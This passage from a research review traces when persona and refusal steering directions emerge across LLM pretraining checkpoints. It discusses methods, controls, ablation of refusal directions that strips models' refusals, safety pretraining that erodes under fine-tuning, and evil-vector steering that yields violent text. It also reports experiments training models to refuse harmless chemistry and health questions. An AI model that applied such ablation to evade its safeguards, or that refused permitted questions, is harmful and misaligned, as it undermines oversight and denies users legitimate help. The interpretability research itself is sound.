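h′ = h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

With c = 0.5, the push has length 10 at the first checkpoint and 100 at the second, half the length of a typical activation in each. The value of μ must come from the model that receives the push, even if the vector comes from another checkpoint.

The same fraction can disturb one model more than another. In Apertus 8B, the "evil" vector at c = 0.5 made early checkpoints incoherent, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 0.2 up to 4.2 trillion tokens and 0.5 afterwards. The larger value of c could account for some of any increase in steering across that boundary.

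Sadeghi and Becker dealt with this by matching side effects. They measured how much steering changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences:

K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p₁)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the predictions without and with steering, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the difference between them, with 0 meaning identical. They compared all directions at the same K, but point out that directions that disturb neutral text equally may not disturb the task equally. For an onset study, the best compromise is probably to scale by the norm, then adjust c at each checkpoint until K reaches a fixed value.

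### Why the model's own text gives only a latest date

Moskvoretskii and colleagues built persona vectors only from continuations that scored above 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. If no continuation from a checkpoint passes, there is no vector to test, even if the direction is already present in the activations. The first successful extraction therefore shows only that the direction had appeared by that checkpoint. They found that persona vectors form within 0.22% of pretraining, but the directions may have appeared earlier.

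A vector can also be noisy when few continuations pass. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested how many examples a stable vector needs on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. For most behaviours, a vector from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one from 500 pairs, and 150 pairs raised it above 0.95. Persona extraction may need fewer examples because it averages over many tokens in each. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues started from only 100 prompts per persona, and a low pass rate leaves far fewer usable continuations. An experimenter can avoid mistaking a noisy vector for a weak one by sampling until every checkpoint has produced the same number of passing continuations.

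The alternative is to give every checkpoint the same prewritten text. Researchers can then extract a direction from step 0, but the word cues that made AUROC misleading in the untrained model return, so the two sets of text must match in vocabulary and form. Using both methods is best, since prewritten text can show an earlier onset and the model's own text can confirm that the direction is tied to something the model does.

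### Controls

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations changes what the model writes. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) took a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3 14B and compared it with 320 random directions at matched side effects. The random directions were nearly perpendicular to the real one but had, on average, 26.5% of its effect. An effect above zero is therefore not enough to show that a direction has appeared.

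Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors had effects three to ten times as large as those of random and shuffled vectors, but they used only three seeds per control. A random vector has a one-in-four chance of beating three others, so their evidence depends on the size of the gap.

Shuffling the labels before computing the direction gives a control vector made from the same text by the same method, but one that should have no meaning. These shuffled vectors often still resemble the real one. If every pair of examples differed by exactly the same vector, d, flipping the sign of some pairs at random would give a shorter average that was still a multiple of d, and rescaling it to full length would restore d or −d. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, 25.3% of the shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. Four of 320 had a larger effect than the real one,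 and all four had a similarity above 0.8. Experimenters who use shuffled vectors should report these similarities, because otherwise a shuffled vector with a strong effect could look like evidence against a real direction.

Subtracting the vector should move the behaviour the other way. In the same experiment, it changed the effect from 4.23 to −3.90. The test prompts should also include cases where the behaviour would be wrong. Luo and colleagues tried their vectors on new questions, and in three of four comparisons, answers improved when the user was wrong but got worse when the user was right. The vectors seemed to make the model contradict people. A supposed refusal vector could similarly make a model unresponsive to everything.

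The full procedure should find no direction in the untrained model (step 0). If AUROC is well above 0.5 there, the experimenter needs to match the prompts better, because raising the threshold would only hide the problem.

Researchers have to test a direction on different prompts from the ones they used to find it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of directions for correct answers, used 200 questions to find each direction and 617 others to measure steering. Researchers also have to choose the layer and steering strength without using the test prompts, because reporting the best of many combinations on those prompts makes chance results look real.

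A judge that scores only the trait, and not coherence, can give nonsense a high score. In one example from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, a continuation that jumped from advice to kill people to an unrelated prison story scored 90.9 out of 100 for evil but 18.8 for coherence.

Fixing the threshold in advance keeps researchers from choosing one that gives the date they prefer. With dozens of checkpoints, such a threshold nearly always exists. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance that a direction must steer at least 10% better than the difference in means to count as an improvement. Their best result for truthfulness was 9.6%, so they recorded a failure.

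### When a null result reflects the method

If steering fails at an early checkpoint, the direction may be absent, or the experimenter may have extracted it badly. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, showed how much the extraction matters. They steered three chat models towards several kinds of behaviour, including refusal, and varied only the activations from which they built the vector. Steering succeeded 47.6% of the time with vectors from the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, and 19.8% of the time with vectors averaged over answers that already displayed the behaviour. Both figures are the best results across many layers and steering strengths.

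Their explanation is that steering works best with activations from the moment when the model is about to act. A behaviour can be read from text that already contains it without the computation that produces it. The standard refusal method uses activations from the tokens just before the answer, while persona vectors average activations over the answer itself. Persona extraction keeps the prompt in context, so it doesn't exactly match the weaker method here. Even so, if refusal and persona directions appear at different points in training, the different extraction methods could explain part of the gap.

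Braun's results help diagnose other failures. Steering Llama 2 7B Chat worked well for some behaviours and poorly for others, and in some cases it pushed individual answers the wrong way. It was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions and when the two groups overlapped less along the steering vector. Scattered differences suggest that one direction summarises the behaviour poorly, though the model may still represent it in a more complicated form. These measurements need no steering, so an experimenter can make them at every checkpoint and report them beside any null result.

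A positive control can show whether the test could have succeeded. When Luo and colleagues steered two models from English into French, both passed the full test that the vector against sycophancy had failed. For an early checkpoint, a suitable control would be something the model has clearly learned by then, perhaps continuing in French or writing in a positive tone. If the control fails too, the failed refusal test is not evidence that the checkpoint lacks a refusal direction.

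Luo and colleagues also recommend testing vectors with a known similarity to the real one. An experimenter could mix the final model's refusal vector with random noise and find how much of the refusal vector the mixture must contain for the test to succeed. If the test detects only vectors with a similarity above 0.8, it would miss a rough early version of the direction.

### A rule for declaring onset

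The following rule combines these precautions for a refusal direction. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but the experimenter should set them before measuring any checkpoint in the main run.

1. Use a pilot run to choose the prompts, layer, side-effect level and minimum coherence. Then keep them fixed.
2. Call the direction *readable* when its AUROC on held-out, matched prompts is at least 0.75 and clearly above the score at step 0.
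3. Call it *steerable* when adding it to its own checkpoint raises refusals of harmless requests by at least 10 percentage points, and by more than any of 99 random vectors with the same side effect. Coherence must stay above the minimum, and the reversed vector must not raise refusals.
4. Require success at two checkpoints in a row, and place the onset between the last failure and the first of these successes.
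5. Where the positive control fails, record the checkpoint as "not measurable".
6. Report how often the unmodified model refuses harmful requests as a separate curve.

The number of random vectors matters because each checkpoint is another chance for a false alarm. With 62 checkpoints and a 5% error rate at each, about three would pass by luck even if no direction ever formed. The chance of beating 99 random vectors by luck is 1%, which lowers the expected number of false alarms to about 0.6. Requiring two successes in a row lowers it further, though neighbouring checkpoints are too similar to count as independent tests.

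Suppose steering fails at step 11,000 and succeeds at steps 12,000 and 13,000. If the positive control worked at all three checkpoints, the direction became steerable between steps 11,000 and 12,000. If the control failed at step 11,000 and at every earlier checkpoint, we can conclude only that the direction was steerable by step 12,000.

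## When do directions appear in training runs whose checkpoints are public?

Two studies have traced steering directions through the public checkpoints of models with about 7 billion parameters. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working persona vectors from OLMo 3 7B after 0.22% of pretraining. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that steering CrystalCoder, a model trained on a mixture of ordinary text and code, towards anger took effect only after about 68% of pretraining. Most of this difference in timing probably comes from how the two groups found and added their vectors.

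### Persona vectors in OLMo 3 7B

OLMo 3's developers released a checkpoint about every 4 billion tokens. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 17 of them, including ten from the first 126 billion tokens. The checkpoints at 4.2 and 8.4 billion tokens gave no usable vector, because the model's text was incoherent or didn't express the trait. The first working vectors came from the checkpoint at 13 billion tokens, or roughly step 3,000.

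By 21 billion tokens, the effect was easy to see. Given the opening "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business", the unmodified model wrote that Alex would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them. The judge model scored this continuation 89.5 out of 100 for evil and 61.6 for coherence.

The evil vector's effect levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector's effect was still weak at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that a vector forms earlier if its trait is common in web text and simple to express, but they didn't count how often each trait occurs in the training data. They also added the humour vector at a lower strength (0.3 of the typical activation length, compared with 0.5 for evil) and at a different layer, so the settings could explain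 part of the difference.

### Early vectors in the finished assistant

The first vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, and this similarity rose steadily for later vectors. Adding an early vector to the finished assistant still brought out the same trait, but later vectors generally had larger effects.

Some arithmetic shows how this is possible. An early vector of length 1 consists of a part along the final vector and a part perpendicular to it, w:

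v_early = 0.3 v_final + 0.95 w

To steer the assistant towards evil, Moskvoretskii and colleagues added a vector 0.55 times as long as its typical activation. The vector had a cosine of 0.3 with the final evil direction, so its component along that direction was about 0.17 of the typical activation length, and its component along w, which is perpendicular to the final direction, was about 0.52. Either the smaller component was enough to produce evil behaviour, or w also leads towards evil. Adding each component separately would show which.

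It is plausible that w contributes, because quite different vectors can produce the same trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted three evil vectors from the final base model, one each from character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. Every pair had a cosine similarity below 0.5, yet each vector raised the average evil score across the three formats by 10 to 13 points out of 100. The text behind the evil vectors also changed during training, with sadism becoming more common early on. They conclude that "the same direction persists", but a family of related directions would explain their results just as well. They also ran their random and shuffled controls only on base checkpoints, so it's unclear how much steering with a random vector would change the assistant.

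They then compared the assistant after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the impoliteness vector, which makes sense if the example answers were polite. The evil and sycophancy vectors weakened mainly during preference optimisation (DPO), and reinforcement learning weakened them little further. This "suppression" means that steering at the same strength raised the trait less. It doesn't measure how often the assistant flatters people without steering.

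Before that drop, supervised fine-tuning had made the evil vector more effective. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think this is because vectors are easier to extract from a model that follows instructions. That could explain the rise where they extracted a new vector at each stage, but they saw the same rise when they added vectors from the base model, which fine-tuning could not have improved. The switch to a chat format for the fine-tuned models might explain it instead.

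### What replicated in Apertus 8B

Apertus 8B is a multilingual model whose training data and tokenizer differ from OLMo 3's. Its developers released a checkpoint about every 210 billion tokens, so the first one comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining, after 16 times as many tokens as the OLMo 3 onset. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract persona vectors from that checkpoint. This fits an early onset but can't confirm one as early as OLMo 3's 0.22%.

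The clearest failure was in Apertus, where evil vectors from the first 87% of pretraining (before 13 trillion tokens) had almost no effect on the finished assistant. The researchers applied the vectors less strongly than in OLMo 3 (0.3 instead of 0.55), which may have been too weak for early vectors, although later ones worked at that strength. Early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked. So whether early vectors work depends on both the trait and the model, and only OLMo 3 provides evidence that early evil vectors do.

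Apertus was easier to steer towards humour than OLMo 3, even though it rarely wrote anything funny when prompted until the last checkpoints. This counts against the idea that humour vectors form late because humour is difficult. The growth of sadism replicated in Apertus, but a decline in one form of sycophancy (indirectness, or failing to address a person's problematic views) did not. Post-training also suppressed the vectors less in Apertus. The researchers tested only the finished Apertus assistant, not the stages before it, so the finding about preference optimisation is still based on one model.

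### Late steering in CrystalCoder

The 68% figure for CrystalCoder needs converting before anyone can compare it with OLMo 3. According to Tao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Crystal*, pretraining had two main phases. The first used 345 billion tokens, 5% of them code, and the second used 927 billion, 63% of them code. She and colleagues took a checkpoint every 15,000 steps and listed the first as 7.00% of training. That matches the second phase alone, which lasted 214,387 steps. At about 4.3 million tokens per step:

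first checkpoint: 345 + 65 = 410 billion tokens

68% of the second phase: 345 + 630 = 975 billion tokens

The anger direction appeared about 77% of the way through the two phases combined. The nearest listed checkpoints are at 63% and 70% of the second phase.

At each checkpoint, She and colleagues followed the same procedure:

1. They briefly fine-tuned the model on dialogues, because the base model didn't respond sensibly to their prompts. It answered an insult with an announcement about a band's new album.
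2. They wrote pairs of short scenarios, one about anger and one about another emotion. Each ended with an unfinished line about its own emotion, such as "The intensity of anger is:".
3. They recorded the activations at the last token and subtracted one member of each pair from the other.
4. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences vary most.
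5. They added this direction at a strength of 40 to each of the top ten layers, and ChatGPT rated how angry the output was.

Anger steering had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust took longer, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of training.

The researchers also tried to steer the model towards correct answers on multiple-choice tests. This lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones. Steering became effective 65% of the way through pretraining for OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, at 90% for RACE, a reading test, and at 98–99% for two other sets of science questions. They note that steering isn't the only possible reason for the earlier improvements, since pretraining was also raising accuracy. For Amber, another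 open model, they measured only how well activations lined up with the emotion vectors, so the evidence that steering starts working late comes from one model.

### Why the dates differ

| | Moskvoretskii and colleagues | She and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OLMo 3 7B | CrystalCoder 7B, nearly half code |
| Concepts | Evil, sycophancy, impoliteness, humour | Six emotions; correct answers |
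| Source of activations | The model's own text, averaged over tokens | Prewritten scenarios, last token only |
| Calculation | Difference in means | First principal component |
| Layers steered | One (16 or 20) | Top ten of 32 |
| Strength | A fraction of typical activation length | Fixed at 40 |
| Fine-tuning of base checkpoints | None | Brief, on dialogues |
| Earliest checkpoint | 4.2 billion tokens | 410 billion tokens |
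| Spacing | 4 billion tokens early on, up to 2.9 trillion later | About 65 billion tokens |
| First success | 13 billion tokens | About 975 billion tokens |

Checkpoint spacing can't explain the gap, because CrystalCoder's first tested checkpoint had already trained on 410 billion tokens, about 32 times as many as OLMo 3 had at its onset, and anger steering still failed. Simple dilution by code can't explain it either, because about 350 billion of those tokens were ordinary text. The choice of concept also seems an unlikely reason, because OLMo 3 was easy to steer towards impoliteness by 21 billion tokens, and impoliteness, which included hostility in the OLMo 3 study, is close to anger.

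The extraction method is a better candidate. PCA finds the direction of greatest variation, which isn't always the direction that separates two groups. Suppose four pairs of prompts give the differences (3, 2), (3, −2), (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean is (3, 0), so the first number carries the concept. But PCA normally subtracts the mean first, which leaves variation only in the second number, so PCA gives (0, 1), perpendicular to the concept. Reversing the order within half of the pairs avoids this, but She and colleagues don't mention doing so. They do report that mean differences can give similar maps of how activations line up with a concept, so their vectors may not have this problem. They left the comparison of steering effects for later work.

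PCA was less reliable at early checkpoints, where the first principal component accounted for about as much of the variation as each of the next few, so the choice among them was close to arbitrary. Steering with a difference in means might have worked well at the same checkpoints.

The steering settings also favoured late checkpoints. She and colleagues tested layers and strengths on CrystalChat, the finished chat model, where the usable range was narrow. At a strength of 40, the happiness vector had no visible effect when applied to five or seven layers but produced cheerful text when applied to eleven. At a strength of 60 on fifteen layers, the model repeated "Share!" and talked about sunny weather. Settings that suit the finished model could easily be too strong or too weak for an early checkpoint, and a fixed strength doesn't adjust for changes in activation length. The paper is also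 inconsistent about the best strength, since its limitations section gives about 10, not 40, as the most effective for the Crystal models.

Fine-tuning could also have hidden anger, because the dialogues taught each checkpoint to behave like a polite assistant. The insult that prompted the band announcement before fine-tuning got the reply "Thank you for the compliment!" afterward. In OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning weakened the impoliteness vector, and it may affect anger similarly. The size of this effect is hard to judge because the paper describes training on a tenth of a 458-million-token dataset, but the listed settings come to only about 0.5 million tokens.

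The layers matter less, but they may have made steering harder throughout. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between 20 emotion vectors in a 1.7B model was 0.36 halfway through the layers, 0.41 three-quarters of the way through, and 0.93 at the last layer, where the anger vector would hardly differ from the others. CrystalCoder's top ten layers cover both the part of that range where the vectors are distinct enough to be useful and the part where they are nearly the same.

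The two groups used different prompts as well as different models, and the choice of prompts could also affect when in training a direction seems to appear. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that the dataset used to extract a vector often explains steering success better than the model does.

Differences in method could also explain why the studies disagree about whether models can express a trait before they can be steered toward it. CrystalCoder could express anger on request before She and colleagues could steer it, and they took this to mean that steerability is a separate ability that develops later. In OLMo 3, even vectors extracted from checkpoints that seldom expressed the trait when prompted steered strongly. If PCA gave noisy vectors at early checkpoints, CrystalCoder would appear to become steerable later than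 it really did.

### The experiment that would decide it

Applying the OLMo 3 procedure to CrystalCoder's public checkpoints, with anger as the trait, would separate the effect of the method from that of the model. The experimenter would use the base models without fine-tuning, compute differences in means from the models' own text, and scale the steering to each checkpoint's activations.

If anger steering works at 410 billion tokens, the late onset came from the method. The experimenter could then restore the fixed strength, PCA and fine-tuning one at a time to see which caused it. If anger steering still fails until about 975 billion tokens, while a positive control such as steering toward a positive tone succeeds, something about CrystalCoder or its training delayed the direction. The first outcome seems more likely, because many features of the original method put early checkpoints at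 a disadvantage. The test needs no new pretraining, and it could include checkpoints from the first phase, which She and colleagues did not use.

### What happens between checkpoints

Some abilities come and go during training, whereas both studies assume that a direction stays once it has appeared. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave OLMo 3 32B subtraction problems after a series of examples whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on. The model could do the arithmetic or continue the count. It scored 81% at 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable, and a single further training step hardly changed the model's answers, so the drop wasn't just measurement noise or a moment of instability in training.

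Personas showed similar jumps. The model was given about 90 harmless biographical facts about Hitler, such as the name of his dog, but not his name. From 2 trillion training tokens onwards, it identified him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions, such as who his doctor was, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. Fine-tuning on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave well beyond coding, made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer.

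Wen and colleagues didn't measure steering directions, which may well be steadier than these behaviours. In the OLMo 3 study, persona vectors from neighbouring sampled checkpoints were similar throughout. But the samples after 415 billion tokens were at 1.2, 3.0 and 5.9 trillion, so a vector could have stopped working and recovered many times between them. Testing ten consecutive released checkpoints from that range would show whether this happens.

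### Refusal appears later in OLMo 2 1B

The public checkpoints suggest that the refusal direction appears later. Labunets compared five released versions of OLMo 2 1B on 60 harmful requests. The base model seldom refused, and ablating the refusal direction made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the requests, and ablation reduced refusals. Ablation was much more effective after preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, even though the direction had hardly changed. In both OLMo models, then, post-training changed how strongly the model responded to an existing direction.

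The result for the base model is weaker evidence because that model rarely refuses, which leaves few refusals to remove. Adding the vector to the base model would be a better test. Maruyama and Pace found that harmfulness directions taken from OLMo 3 about 7% of the way through pretraining could already influence refusal in the finished assistant, so part of what refusal relies on may form early. She and colleagues also looked at refusal in CrystalCoder, but measured only how well activations lined up with the direction.

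### Does an early date reveal the cause?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues infer from their dates that a persona is "not built by alignment" and that post-training inherits it from pretraining. This is partly right, because post-training can't have produced a vector that already worked at 13 billion tokens. For the traits that became steerable in OLMo 3's base checkpoints, this rules out the pure form of the post-training hypothesis, in which no direction works before post-training.

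The claim about inheritance needs more evidence. Moskvoretskii and colleagues only added early vectors to the assistant, which shows that the assistant responds to them, but its own flattery might depend on something else. Post-training could have built a new mechanism for sycophancy and left the old direction in place. A researcher could test this by ablating the early vector in the assistant and checking whether it flatters people less.

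Nor do the dates show which pretraining text produced the vectors. OLMo 3's pretraining data were randomly shuffled, so the model's exposure to every kind of text grew in step. If a fraction f of the data is of one kind, then after T tokens the model has trained on about

E = f × T

tokens of that kind. Suppose novels make up 2% of the data and chatbot transcripts 0.01% (both figures invented). After 13 billion tokens, the model has trained on 260 million tokens of novels and 1.3 million tokens of transcripts, perhaps 1,300 conversations. After 26 billion tokens, both amounts have doubled. No checkpoint has one without the other, which is why this run can't separate the general-text and dialogue hypotheses.

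The data mix does change in midtraining, which makes the late checkpoints harder to interpret. According to *Olmo 3*, the 100 billion midtraining tokens include 1.1 billion from Tülu 3, a set of example conversations made for post-training, and 5 billion from the instruction collection FLAN. Nearly 8 billion more are step-by-step reasoning, much of it written by other AI models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues grouped midtraining checkpoints with the last part of pretraining. If vectors from this group work better in the assistant, this assistant-style data could be the reason, rather than further training on general text.

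Other things besides the data change during a run. In CrystalCoder's second phase, the learning rate fell from about 0.0088 to 0.00014. A direction that appears late in that phase might need more text, or might form only once the updates are small enough. The boundary between the two phases is more informative, because the share of code jumped from 5% to 63% while the learning rate, apart from a brief warm-up, was almost the same on both sides. If a direction suddenly weakened there, that would suggest the new mix was responsible, but no parallel run continued on the old mix for comparison.

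Wen and colleagues made such a comparison on a small scale. They continued training one OLMo 3 32B checkpoint on three selections of its pretraining data. Performance on the counting test kept jumping with a random selection, but settled in the intended direction with data chosen to encourage either copying the pattern or doing the arithmetic. Since all three branches started from the same weights, the choice of data probably caused the difference. But they chose the data by its effect on this one test in the original run, so we can't tell what in the text mattered.

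For persona vectors, a branch would have to start before 13 billion tokens, because by then the direction already exists. Training from scratch is simpler than branching that early, and it takes relatively little compute because the direction appears so soon. Training a 7B model on 13 billion tokens takes about 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 1.3 × 10¹⁰, or 5.5 × 10²⁰, operations, roughly half the compute of the 1.7B runs by Minder and colleagues. Two such runs, one with chatbot transcripts and one without, would test whether the early persona vectors depend on the transcripts.

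## Does a refusal direction depend on refusal data?

The first evidence came from existing models. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to three base models and to the chat models built on them. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%.

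The researchers then computed refusal directions from both versions of each model and added them to the base models. Adding either direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests and begin to refuse harmless ones too. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, ablation removed nearly all of the base model's refusals. Chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that the base models already had.

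Both of those models came out after ChatGPT and might have been trained on its output. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on text written before ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt. Adding its own refusal direction often produced "incompetent refusals", in which the model replies that it doesn't understand the request or can't help. Ablating that direction didn't stop the base model from refusing. In Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA 1, ablation worked with Vicuna's own direction but not with the base model's, so chat training may have added a new refusal mechanism instead of strengthening the old one. Kissane and colleagues point out that LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which sometimes repeats the request instead of answering, so the lack of ChatGPT text may not be why it differs from the other two.

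### Were they really base models?

Several readers objected that modern "base" models have often learned from much more than ordinary web text. Qwen2's pretraining data includes instruction data and some text written by earlier Qwen models. Gemma 2's developers filtered out unsafe text. One reader suggested that this filtering could by itself cause refusals, since it removes examples of people complying with harmful requests, but later withdrew the idea because LLaMA 1 refuses too.

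In a test described in the comments, Pythia 12B, an open model trained on a public corpus from 2020 called the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt described a "helpful, detailed, and polite" assistant, it refused all of them, often incompetently. A base model continues a text in whatever voice the prompt sets up, and polite assistants in fiction and on web forums sometimes decline requests. Its refusal rate therefore depends heavily on the prompt, so the 48% figure is hard to compare with results from other studies.

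The counting method may also count some of a weak base model's plain failures to answer as refusals. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) uses the same method and publishes its list of phrases, which includes "I don't" and "I am not". An answer that begins "I don't know how to do that" would count as a refusal.

Even with these problems, the results count against the idea that refusing begins only in post-training. LLaMA 1 and Pythia also show that a model can learn to refuse without any text from ChatGPT, though not that it can do so without refusals in its training data, since both corpora must contain many refusals by people.

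Comparing more released chat models wouldn't help much, because their developers don't disclose the safety data they used. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives this as a reason for fine-tuning base models instead. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, for example, complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in that study, and outsiders can't tell which part of its training was responsible.

### Adding refusals to pretraining

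The best-known attempt to control this data is SafeLM, a family of 1.7B models. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and turned the harmful part into three kinds of training data:

- *SafeWeb* has about 100 billion tokens of harmful text rewritten to explain the danger, for example as a conversation between a parent and a child.
- *RefuseWeb* turns the most harmful texts (scores 4 and 5) into dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and someone else politely declines. The researchers replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations, so the refusals don't all come from a chatbot.
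- *Moral Education* rewrites those dialogues as articles about why the behaviour is wrong.

Every model then went through the same kind of post-training, which included refusals, and nearly all of them came to refuse harmful requests. Differences appeared only when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models further on school mathematics, which tends to erode safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

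| Pretraining data | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score 0, plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Refusal dialogues lowered the rate by 8.5 percentage points. The refusals may have caused this drop, but the dialogues also introduced the most harmful topics, which the earlier filtering had removed completely, and the model may have benefited from learning about those topics. Maini and colleagues could have tested this by training a model on their moral education articles without the refusal dialogues, because the articles cover the same topics, mostly without anyone declining a request. Their series adds the articles only after the dialogues, so it can't separate the effect of the refusals from the effect of the topics.

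The model in the second row, which had learned only from harmless text, became the least safe, even though its post-training contained refusals. Apparently, refusals in post-training last longer if the model has already learned something about what it is supposed to refuse.

Sam and colleagues used the same data to vary when safety training began, then trained linear probes on the resulting models' activations to separate safe from unsafe web pages. The probes worked better the earlier the safety data started, in the first, middle and last layers. The improvement was slight unless the training text included a special tag that marked harmful passages. The tag appeared only in harmful text, so learning to predict it meant learning almost exactly the distinction that the probes measured.

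Models given safety data from the start of pretraining separated harmful text best, but with ordinary decoding, those first given it after 20% or 60% of pretraining were generally the most resistant to harmful requests. Starting early helped most with a decoding method that discards continuations likely to lead to the tag. This suggests that recognising harm and refusing it are at least partly different abilities. However, the probes used web pages, not requests, and the contribution of refusals is unclear because the safety data were mixed.

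### Ablation in the SafeLM models

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) came closer to measuring the direction itself. It computed a refusal direction from each of six SafeLM chat models with different pretraining data, and compared each model's refusals before and after removing that direction. Each model answered 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and ChatGPT-5 judged the answers. Its judgements agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of ten prompts per model.

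The models pretrained on unfiltered text or only on harmless text lost many of their refusals. So did the model pretrained with rewritten harmful text, although it had refused the most harmful prompts beforehand. Adding either refusal dialogues or harm tags to the rewritten text made the drop in refusals smaller, and the model with all three had the smallest drop.

Agnihotri and colleagues argue from this that varied safety data spread the signals behind refusal across many directions, so removing one direction has less effect. They also conclude that "refusal-only" training is fragile, but none of the six models was trained that way. The only models with refusal dialogues in pretraining also had rewritten text, and they were among the more robust.

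The direction has a more basic problem. The researchers describe subtracting each group's average from its activations before running PCA on both groups together. That subtraction removes the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts. In the worked example from the first section, the harmful prompts had activations (7, 1) and (5, 5) and the harmless ones (4, −3) and (2, 1), so the difference in means was (3, 4). After subtraction, both groups become (1, −2) and (−1, 2), and PCA gives the direction (1, −2). Removing that direction shrinks the distance between the group averages only from 5 to about 4.5, and later layers could still easily tell the groups apart.

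In a real model, PCA might still find something close to the refusal direction, for instance if some harmful prompts trigger refusal much more strongly than others. It evidently found something relevant in Llama 3.3, which lost many refusals, but Qwen3 lost none. A small loss could therefore mean that a model's refusals are robust or that PCA picked an unrelated direction, and the study has no control to distinguish these explanations. It also reports no error bars. With 50 prompts, a refusal rate of 80% has a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points.

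Cases where removing a direction weakened refusal are more informative than cases where it didn't. The model pretrained on unfiltered web text had no synthetic refusal dialogues in that data, yet after post-training its refusals depended partly on a direction that the researchers could remove. Chang and colleagues similarly found, using the standard method, that ablating a model's own refusal direction doubled its vulnerability to plain harmful requests in all twelve models they tested. A chat model can evidently develop a working refusal direction without anyone adding refusals to its pretraining data. But all of these models had refusals in their post-training data, and ordinary web text also contains some.

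### How refusal training could produce a direction

If the added refusals in pretraining aren't necessary, those in post-training are the obvious alternative. Labunets studied how they might create the direction. When a model trains on one example, the activation h changes by approximately

Δh ≈ −η J Jᵀ g

Here g is the training signal at that activation, J describes how the activation depends on the model's weights, and η is the size of the training step. Labunets calculated these changes in the finished OLMo 2 1B Instruct for harmful prompts paired with refusals, harmful answers or random English words. Training towards refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction, while training towards the other two moved them the opposite way. In the layer used to find the refusal direction, the main axis of the changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with that direction.

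This fits the idea that refusal training builds the direction, but it would probably also fit if the direction had come from somewhere else. The finished model already has a direction that makes "I'm sorry" more likely, so a training step that makes "I'm sorry" more likely should move activations along it. A stronger test would calculate these activation changes in the base model, before any refusal training, and check whether they predict the direction that appears afterwards.

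Labunets's fine-tuning experiment is better evidence of cause. It used 40 harmless chemistry questions and trained copies of the chat model to refuse them. The questions were the same each time, but the refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different words. A quantity called the stable rank measures how spread out the training targets are:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals with the most common opening)

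The stable rank is 1 if all 40 refusals begin with "I" and 8 if they are split evenly among eight openings. To compare the copies fairly, Labunets used the first checkpoint of each that refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the activation changes were less concentrated along a single direction, and ablation removed fewer refusals.

Only the refusals differed between the copies, so their wording probably changed the form of the refusal direction, at least in this model and with these few prompts. The experiment doesn't show whether the direction would exist without refusal data, because every copy started from a chat model that already had one. Starting from the base model would be much more informative.

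The chemistry questions were harmless, but the model still learned to refuse them. Rathi and Radford likewise taught models to refuse ordinary health questions. So refusal training can teach a model to refuse questions about a subject it has no reason to treat as harmful.

### Comparing base and post-trained directions

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, started from base models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways:

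- supervised fine-tuning on good answers
- the same, with written reasoning about whether each request is safe
- ORPO, a preference method that trains on pairs of good and bad answers

In all three models, every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. The directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. In Gemma, their cosine similarity was about 0.8 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the late ones.

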